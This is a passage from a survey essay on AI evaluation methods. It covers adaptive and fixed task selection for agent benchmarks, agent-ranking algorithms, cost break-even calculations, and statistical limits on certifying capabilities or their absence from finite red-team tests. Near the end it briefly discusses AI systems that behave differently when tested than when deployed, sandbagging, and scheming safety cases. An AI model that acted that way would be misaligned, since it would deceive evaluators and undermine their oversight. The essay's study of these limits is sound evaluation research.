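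Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, also warn that choosing tasks by information alone tends to select ones that are too hard and too similar, which makes score estimates worse. They instead divide the tasks into bands of difficulty and choose the most informative ones within each band.

However, one ability can be enough on other benchmarks. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, tested adaptive selection with a two-parameter model on 107 systems that had attempted SWE-bench Verified and 65 that had attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0. When testing each system, they excluded all systems built on the same model family from the calibration. They scored randomly and adaptively selected tasks with the same statistical model, so the table isolates the effect of selection. Errors are again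 in percentage points.

| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified, random | SWE-bench Verified, adaptive | Terminal-Bench 2.0, random | Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

If error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, 20 adaptive tasks gave about the same error as 40 random ones would on SWE-bench Verified and 36 on Terminal-Bench. This is good evidence that adaptive selection can halve the number of agent runs. However, with no runs at all, guessing that a system will match the average score of the others gives an error of 13.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 15.5 on Terminal-Bench.

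Two differences may explain why modeling one ability worked here and not at Meta. The two-parameter model lets a tester avoid tasks that discriminate poorly, which the Rasch model can't identify. The systems here also came from many developers and varied widely in overall ability, while two versions of the same agent may differ only on certain subjects. A tester who compares versions of one agent therefore has more reason to model several abilities.

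A better initial estimate of ability can also help a short test. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) estimates an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for its language model and one for its scaffold (the prompts, tools and other software around the model). If others have already tested the model and the scaffold in different combinations, the tester can start the estimate for a new combination near its probable ability instead of at 0.

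### Learning more from each run

An agent's run contains much more information than whether it passed or failed. Johnson and Helm had a language model summarize how each system went about a task, including how it found the relevant code and whether it checked its fix. They placed systems with similar summaries close together and predicted a new system's score from its neighbors. With one random task from SWE-bench Verified, adding this information to the statistical model reduced the error from 12.7 to 8.1 points.

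The benefit shrinks as the test gets longer. With 20 adaptive tasks, the error on SWE-bench Verified was 3.4 points with or without the summaries. The method also needs many earlier systems. With five random tasks, the error was 8.1 points with 20 earlier systems and 6.3 with all 107. Shi and colleagues instead cut the cost of each run by stopping it early and predicting whether the agent would have succeeded. Both approaches can work with fixed or random tasks, so a tester can save money without waiting for one result before choosing the next task.

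### Why the team chose a fixed subset

Although the adaptive test that measured several abilities was the most accurate, She and Lin's team deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. The team wanted the advantages of fixed tests, such as a known workload and question-by-question comparisons between versions. The company's testing system also runs questions in parallel, and an adaptive test would have needed extra software to choose questions one at a time.

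Running the questions one at a time could cause a serious delay. A complete run takes three hours, so an adaptive test of 100 questions would finish sooner only if each question took less than 1.8 minutes. Choosing questions in batches would reduce the delay, but the result of one question could not guide the choice of others in the same batch.

The fixed subsets also worked on other agents without recalibration. On 299 runs of five other agent families, the average error with 200 questions was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. The results varied by family, and in one the 100-question subset did worse than random questions, with an error of 3.55 points compared with 3.32.

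The fixed subsets needed little calibration data. A 200-question subset based on 14 runs from a single day had an error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 using all 287 runs. The error of 100-question subsets varied more with the choice of calibration runs, from 2.04 to 2.97 points. The lowest of these errors is close to the adaptive test's 1.97, so the adaptive test's lead with 100 questions may be smaller than the main results suggest. Its lead is clearer with 200 questions, because no fixed subset of this kind had an error below 1.35.

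These results come from one organization and one benchmark, and She and Lin tested only the fixed subsets on other agents. They also did not measure how often a short test would miss a regression (a loss of ability after an update) or reverse a decision to release a new version. Suppose an update causes an agent to start failing 10 of the 519 questions. The true score falls by 1.9 points, but a fixed subset of 100 questions has about a 12% chance of containing none of the 10. In that case, every later run would miss the problem too, because the questions never change. Drawing a new random sample for each run would give another chance to catch it.

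*Evaluating More with Less* (2026), which compares ways to choose tasks on ten public agent benchmarks, treats exposing failures early and estimating the success rate as separate goals. Choosing tasks that an agent will probably fail helps find faults, but the agent's raw score on those tasks would be far below its overall success rate.

### Ranking several agents at once

Testers who want to rank agents can choose which agents to run as well as which tasks. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) define this problem as a series of rounds. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives a score for each agent, and produces a new ranking of all the agents. They average the ranking error over all rounds because the aim is to reduce it as early as possible.

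Their measure of error combines finding the best k of m agents with putting them in the right order:

Error = α × (share of the true top k missed) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs within the true top k in the wrong order)

The weight α is (m − k)/(m − 1). With eight agents and k = 3, α is 5/7. An algorithm that finds two of the top three and puts all three in the right order relative to each other has an error of 5/7 × 1/3, or about 0.24. The error depends only on finding the best agent when k = 1, and only on the order when k = 8.

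Lanctot and colleagues compared 17 algorithms. The simplest ranks agents by their average score. Others count each task as a vote on which agent is better, or treat the agents as slot machines and return more often to the ones that seem to pay best. Elo, a rating system from chess, gives each agent a rating R and predicts that agent A will beat agent B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

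A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. The formula is the Rasch model on a different scale, with an opponent in place of an item.

In simulations with eight agents and 50 tasks, when rankings were mostly consistent across tasks, Elo had an average error of 0.009 for the top three, compared with 0.003 for plain averaging. But on recorded results for 57 Atari games, plain averaging had an error of 0.242 and Elo 0.033. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for the ranking that conflicts least with the individual comparisons, did best there, with an error of 0.019. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is a consistently reliable choice.

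The Atari comparison favors methods that count wins. Nobody knows the true ranking of those agents, so Lanctot and colleagues judged methods against the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings from individual games. That ranking ignores the size of each win, which average scores reflect.

Elo chose both tasks and agents at random, so its good results are not evidence for adaptive testing. Only three of the 17 algorithms used earlier results to choose tasks. Two were versions of Nash averaging, which favors tasks on which the agents do badly, and both did poorly. The third repeatedly looks for a small set of tasks that represents the range of rankings across all tasks. It had the lowest error in simulations where the agents' rankings differed greatly from task to task, 0.037 compared with 0.050 for Elo, but it did worse than Elo on Atari.

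The experiments also used far more runs than most agent testers can afford. Each simulation had 10,000 rounds with two agents per round, which makes 20,000 runs, or an average of 50 attempts by each agent at each task. At $1.84 per run, that would cost about $37,000, compared with $736 for running every agent on every task once, so the results are more relevant to cheap simulated games than to agents that fix software.

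For expensive agents, Ndzomga recommends a fixed set of the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation between agents' scores on this set and on the full benchmark was 0.92, against an average of 0.81 for random sets of the same size. On Terminal-Bench, both kinds of set averaged 0.98. Ndzomga estimates that 5 to 10 agents must complete the full benchmark before the method becomes reliable, and about 15 before the choice of tasks is stable. Ndzomga advises against the method if the tester expects too few later runs to recover the cost of those full runs.

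### Predicting agent scores from cheap questions

A tester could also avoid running the agent at all. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predict a model's score on an agent benchmark from its answers to 100 ordinary questions, which need no tools or special environment. They chose the questions from about 59,700 items across 19 benchmarks.

Song and colleagues' method favors questions on which earlier models' results follow the same order as their agent scores, and questions that capture the main patterns in results across the whole pool. A regression converts a new model's answers into a predicted agent score. They tested this on 14 models, predicting each model's score after choosing the questions and fitting the regression with the other 13.

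| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistance) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |

At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, the 100 questions for SWT-Bench cost about 80 cents, while the full benchmark of 430 tasks costs about $420. Song and colleagues report that matching the accuracy of their questions with a random sample of agent tasks costs roughly 100 times as much.

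The error on SWE-bench Verified is low, but the rank correlation is only 0.67. The models' scores were probably close together, so even a poor prediction would have a low error. Most of the questions chosen for this benchmark involve visual puzzles or web pages, although its tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models well. Some may also have been chosen by chance, since a pool of 59,700 questions will contain many whose results happen to match the order of 13 models.

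Calibration also takes many queries. At the same prices, running one model on the whole pool costs about $890, so running 14 models costs about $12,500. Running all four agent benchmarks in full costs about $1,270 per model, so a tester who had to pay for calibration would recover the money by skipping full runs for about ten new models. Song and colleagues add that the predictions may fail for models unlike those used for calibration.

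PACE also predicts how well a model would do in one scaffold, the one used for all 14 models. If developers change an agent's tools or prompts but keep its model, the model's answers to the cheap questions stay the same, and so does the predicted score. The method can help choose a model for an agent, but it would miss many of the changes that Meta's developers need to test.

### Counting the full cost

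The number of queries saved per system is therefore only part of the calculation. Suppose a tester has a suite of 519 tasks, which cost $2 and take 10 minutes each, and can accept an average error of about 2 points. Based on She and Lin's results, this takes about 180 random tasks or 100 adaptive ones, so the adaptive test saves about 80 tasks, or $160, for each new system.

The tester first has to run some systems on the whole suite for calibration. If 14 systems are enough, as they were for She and Lin's fixed subsets, calibration adds $9,492 to the total cost, because it requires 339 more tasks per system than the 180 random tasks the tester would have run anyway. The adaptive test then saves $160 on each new system, so it breaks even after 60 new systems. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody has shown that 14 systems are enough to calibrate a test with several abilities.

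Including the cost of waiting changes the result. With enough machines, a random sample takes 10 minutes, while an adaptive test that runs 100 tasks one after another takes almost 17 hours. If each hour of delay costs the developers $20, the extra wait costs $330, more than twice the saving. At that rate, the adaptive test never breaks even.

Suppose the tester instead runs 10 batches of 11 tasks, using 10 extra tasks to make up for choosing them in groups. The test takes 100 minutes, so the extra delay costs $30. The tester saves $140 on tasks and $110 overall, and breaks even after 87 systems.

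Repeated trials raise both the calibration cost and the savings per system. If the tester runs every task three times because the agent behaves randomly, calibration adds $28,476, and adaptive testing saves $420 on tasks for each new system. The trials can run in parallel, so the delay still costs $30 per system. The net saving is $390 per system, and the tester breaks even after 74 systems.

| Adaptive test | Extra calibration cost | Net saving per new system | New systems needed to break even |
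|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, ignoring delay | $9,492 | $160 | 60 |
| One task at a time, delay included | $9,492 | −$170 | Never |
| Batches of 11, delay included | $9,492 | $110 | 87 |
| Batches of 11, three trials per task | $28,476 | $390 | 74 |
| Batches of 11, calibration results already available | $0 | $110 | 1 |

The general formula for the break-even number is

N = K × r × c × (M − R) / [r × c × (R − A) − D]

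K is the number of calibration systems, r is the number of trials per task, c is the cost of one trial, and M is the number of tasks in the suite. R and A are the numbers of tasks needed to reach the same accuracy with random and adaptive selection, and D is the cost of the extra delay for each system. If the denominator is zero or negative, the adaptive test never pays.

A higher price per task has little effect on N because it raises the cost of calibration along with the savings. With batches and one trial per task, going from $2 to $20 per task lowers the break-even number only from 87 to 70, and no price can bring it below 68. Whether the calibration results already exist matters more. Meta had hundreds of complete runs from normal development, so an adaptive test could have saved money from the first new version if the delay cost little. A small team that has to pay for its own calibration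 would need to test dozens of new systems to break even, before the agents changed enough to require calibration again.

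## What a finite number of tests cannot establish

Even a tester who runs thousands of queries sees only a small share of the situations in which a system will be used. That is usually enough to estimate an average score, but some decisions depend on stronger claims. A hospital may need to know that a system reads prescriptions correctly on every ward, and a regulator may need to know that a model cannot plan a cyberattack at all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves a system has the capability it displayed. But a single success or failure does not establish that the system would do the same in every situation.

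In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu and colleagues work out when a finite test can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They require the test's estimate to be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, for every system in the class. If ε is 5 percentage points and δ is 5%, the estimate may be off by more than 5 points at most one time in 20. The tester may choose queries adaptively but sees only the responses.

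### Testing in many environments

An environment, such as one hospital ward or one customer, is a source with its own mix of tasks. Wu and colleagues ask how many queries a tester needs to estimate a system's failure rate in each of m environments. If the environments have nothing in common, the number grows in proportion to m/ε².

For a single ward, about 385 random tasks give an estimate within 5 points with 95% confidence. For 20 wards, the tester needs about 914 tasks per ward, or 18,300 in total, to be 95% confident that all 20 estimates are that close.

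Choosing queries adaptively does not change this growth rate. In the proof, each environment contains a single task, and a separate coin toss decides whether the system fails it slightly more or slightly less than half the time, so results in one environment give no information about the others. Telling the two failure rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² runs. However the tester divides n queries among the m environments, at least one environment receives no more than n/m of them on average.

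Wu and colleagues add that estimating only the worst failure rate is no easier. Their coin-toss construction does not quite show this, because a large family would almost certainly include a bad environment, so the tester could guess the worst rate without running any tests. But the claim holds for a family with at most one bad environment, because the tester then has to search for it, as with the one hidden failure among 100 tasks.

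### One sample for overlapping environments

Most real environments share some tasks, so one result can count toward several estimates. The tester draws tasks from a single distribution q and weights each result by p/q, where p is the task's probability in the environment of interest. A task twice as common in that environment as under q counts double.

The sample works well if no environment's distribution p differs too much from q, as measured by the χ²-divergence, Σ p²/q − 1, which is 0 when p and q are the same. The χ²-radius, V, is the divergence of the worst-covered environment under the best possible q. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² is enough.

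Suppose a company offers an assistant that handles ten types of task, and each customer uses five of them equally often. There are 252 ways to choose five types from ten, so there are 252 possible kinds of customer. If the tester samples all ten types equally, the divergence for every customer is 5 × (0.2²/0.1) − 1 = 1. About half the sampled tasks are relevant to any one customer, so, apart from the logarithmic term, the tester needs about twice as many tasks to cover all 252 kinds with one sample as to cover one kind alone.

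| 252 customers | χ²-radius V | 1 + V |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same mix of tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Each uses five of the same ten types | 1 | 2 |
| No two share any tasks | 251 | 252 |

The logarithmic term arises because the tester must be right about every environment at once. Wu and colleagues show that even an adaptive tester cannot always avoid this term, but it grows slowly. They also extend the method to infinitely many environments by using one environment to represent others with nearly the same mix of tasks. For example, suppose every task has k on/off features, each on with the same unknown probability. The number of queries needed to cover every possible value of that probability grows only a little faster than √k.

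A large radius can overstate how difficult testing is. Suppose a rare type of task makes up 1% of one environment but only one in a million of the tester's sample. The divergence is about 100, yet ignoring the rare type would change the estimated failure rate by at most 1 percentage point. For this reason, the proof that the number of queries must grow with V covers only testers who don't badly undersample any environment's tasks. The method also assumes the tester knows how common each task is in each environment, which a developer may not know before release.

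### Rules with a few hidden exceptions

An average failure rate leaves room for a few errors, but the claim that a system always adds correctly leaves none. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, pairs of 32-bit numbers (whole numbers up to about 4.3 billion). Wu and colleagues prove that no feasible number of queries can reliably count a system's errors on a family of this size, even roughly. For n-bit inputs and a tolerated miscount of M, the argument runs as follows:

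1. A coin toss decides whether the system is perfect or gives wrong answers on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. The block's position is random.
2. While every answer is correct, the tester learns almost nothing about where the block might be. An adaptive tester's queries up to the first error are therefore no better than a list written in advance.
3. A list of T queries has a chance of at most about T × (2M + 1)/2^n of hitting the block. If this is no more than 1/4, the flawed system gives a perfect record at least three quarters of the time.
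4. After a perfect record, the tester must report some number of errors. If it is M or less, it is too low for the flawed system. If it is more than M, it is too high for the perfect one. Either way, the tester is wrong at least 3/8 of the time overall.

For an exact count, M is 0, and a tester must query more than a quarter of all inputs to be right two thirds of the time. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, that is about 4.6 × 10^18 queries, which would take 146,000 years at a million per second. A tester who tolerates a miscount of up to a million still needs more than 2 trillion queries.

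Assuming the system is simple does not help much. A program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input is inside the block, so the flawed system can be barely more complicated than the perfect one. The theorem covers logic circuits of limited size, and Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that real systems contain such blocks. A tester can also still show that errors are rare. If a system adds 299 random pairs correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than 1% of pairs. But two million errors would be about one error per nine trillion pairs, far too rare for a random sample to find.

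A stronger assumption can make certification easy. A parity function reports whether an odd number of certain switches are on. If a system is known to compute some parity function but uses the wrong set of switches, it answers exactly half of all inputs incorrectly. Five random queries then expose the error with 97% probability. Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example of a class whose structure makes certification possible.

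### What a record without successes shows

To argue that a system lacks a capability, a tester can run n independent trials and report that none succeeded. A system with a success rate of p fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand with an influential 1983 warning that observing no events does not mean there is no risk. Medical researchers later recommended reporting such upper bounds for complications that had not yet occurred.

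*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The last column of the table is for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without success | Chance of no successes in 520 trials at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% |
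| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

If no attempt on AdvBench succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Whether that is low enough depends on how many attempts people will make. A success rate of 0.01% would still produce about 100 successes in a million attempts. At $1.84 per agent run, the average in the study by Kapoor and colleagues, ruling out that rate would cost about $55,000.

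*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats claims of absence as a formal test. The tester sets a threshold, such as 1%, and claims that the capability is absent only if the results would be improbable if the true success rate were at or above that threshold. A few successes do not necessarily rule out the claim, but they increase the number of trials needed. With one success, it takes 473 trials to show that the rate is below 1%. The paper also applies the test to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

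They also propose a version based on Wald's sequential test, which uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This version cannot shorten the 299-trial test, because stopping earlier after seeing only failures would wrongly clear a system with a 1% success rate more than 5% of the time. The 40% figure probably comes from a comparison with longer tests that allow some successes. For example, a fixed test that should also clear a system with a 0.1% success rate at least 95% of the time needs 628 trials and allows two successes. By Wald's formula, the sequential test takes about 390 trials on average for that system, which is 37% fewer.

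Checking many capabilities requires more trials for each one, because each check is another chance to clear a system wrongly. The simplest correction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk equally among the capabilities. With 20 capabilities, each gets a risk of 0.25%, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 597 trials per capability instead of 299.

### Adaptive searches for a hidden capability

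The rule of three requires independent trials, and an adaptive tester's queries are not independent. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so an expert who makes 100 attempts to get a harmful answer, each based on the last response, cannot claim the 3% upper bound that 100 independent trials would allow. To run a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different expert or random seed and no shared information.

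Related prompts are not independent either. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

However, a single adaptive campaign can provide much more evidence than a single prompt. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have a dangerous capability and 10% of models that do not. If it fails, the odds that the model has the capability fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If 520 random prompts produce no harmful responses, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. Lowering those odds by a factor of 9 would take about 4,400 such prompts.

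This argument supports adaptive testing only if the tester knows both success rates. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of models whether or not they have the capability, its failure is not evidence either way. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which the tester first tries the procedure on a model known to have the capability. The 90% and 10% in the example are invented, and few laboratories publish the figures needed to replace them.

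### Tasks with several steps

A dangerous task may have so many steps that an agent will very rarely complete it. Testers can then divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and see whether it reaches the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what testers can conclude from a clean record depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

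In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this record is consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone, which gives a 0.006% chance of passing all four in a row. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four in a row to complete the task, and its chance of doing so stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, not necessarily in a row, and its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for only ten attempts.

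The result also applies to agents that learn during deployment, provided that no experience raises their chance of passing a milestone above the rate in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the milestone tests do not check it. An agent that learned from its first failure could violate it.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Developers also worry about failures they have not thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure. Many kinds of failure seen only once suggest that there are more to find, so the classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of outputs. If 500 coding sessions contain four kinds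 of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 4/500, or 0.8%.

A developer will naturally check the bound after every few sessions and stop when it looks low enough. With an ordinary confidence bound, each extra check increases the risk of stopping at a value that is low only by chance. The new bound holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so the developer can stop at any time. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than the Good–Turing bounds that Li and colleagues used for comparison, including one that is valid only for a fixed number of sessions.

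The bound works with adaptive task selection if the tester knows how the selection changes the mix of tasks and can correct for it, much as Factorized Active Querying does for scores. It limits the total probability of unseen failures, so it doesn't measure how serious they are. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions could be catastrophic but barely affect the bound.

### From the test to real use

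All these bounds apply only to the conditions the tester sampled, unless an assumption links those conditions to real use. Suppose a system fails on only one type of request, which makes up 0.01% of a test's prompts and 90% of real use. It has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test prompts without failing, but it would fail most of its users. Kaur uses the same reasoning to show that a test with no failures does not, by itself, place any limit on harm in deployment.

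There is some evidence that this gap matters. Prompts in two safety benchmarks had an average similarity in meaning of 0.19 to one another but only 0.055 to 9,089 real user queries. Kaur notes that those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts could still resemble real attacks.

A system may also respond differently because it is being tested. Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers systems that behave differently in testing and deployment, and proves lower bounds on the error of any estimate of their deployment risk based only on their responses.

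In its template for arguing that a system lacks a dangerous capability, the UK's AI Security Institute therefore requires the developer to explain why the test was sufficient, in addition to reporting failed attempts. For example, the developer can show that it followed best practices to prevent sandbagging and got the best performance out of the system. The institute considers the template suitable for systems with low capability and advises less confidence as results approach the danger threshold.

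Some reviewers want evidence in addition to tests. Google DeepMind published a safety case, or structured argument, that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the safety case relied almost entirely on behavioral tests without arguing that such tests were enough. Traditional safety engineering also uses formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

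### What elimination can still guarantee

Defenders of elimination can accept all these limits because they never claimed to certify an arbitrary system. AIA's guarantee holds only within a declared hypothesis class, but that class can support broad conclusions. In the delivery example, one failed load with the package elsewhere was enough to conclude that the agent can never load a package that is not at the agent's location. Random sampling without assumptions about the agent would need 299 failed loads to show that the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time.

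Addition shows how a declared class can let one test establish correctness on every input. Suppose the tester assumes that a system adds column by column, writes down every carry and applies the same table to every column. The table has 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. A single sum of two suitably chosen 200-digit numbers uses every entry once. If the system gets all the digits and carries right, it must add numbers of any length correctly. The theorem about hidden errors does not apply, because a system with a block of wrong answers is outside the class.

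The tester can state this assumption in one sentence, so anyone who doubts it knows what to check. Wu and colleagues recommend that certification claims state their assumptions about the task family. They also suggest treating evaluation as a series of decisions about what to ask next, which is how elimination works.

But a finite test often cannot prove that an assumption is true. AIA assumes the agent is deterministic, which is itself a claim of absence because it means that repeating a query never produces a different response. After 299 independent repetitions with identical responses, the agent could still respond differently almost 1% of the time. The guarantees for agents with random behavior do not remove this problem, because they hold only as the number of samples grows without limit.

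Random sampling also needs an assumption, but about the tasks rather than the system, because the sample must represent real use or the tester must know how to correct for the difference. A tester can use both approaches on the adding system by running the 200-digit sum and then 299 random pairs from the expected workload. If all the answers are correct, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate on that workload is below 1%, whether or not the system works column by column. If it does work that way, the tester can also claim that it adds perfectly.
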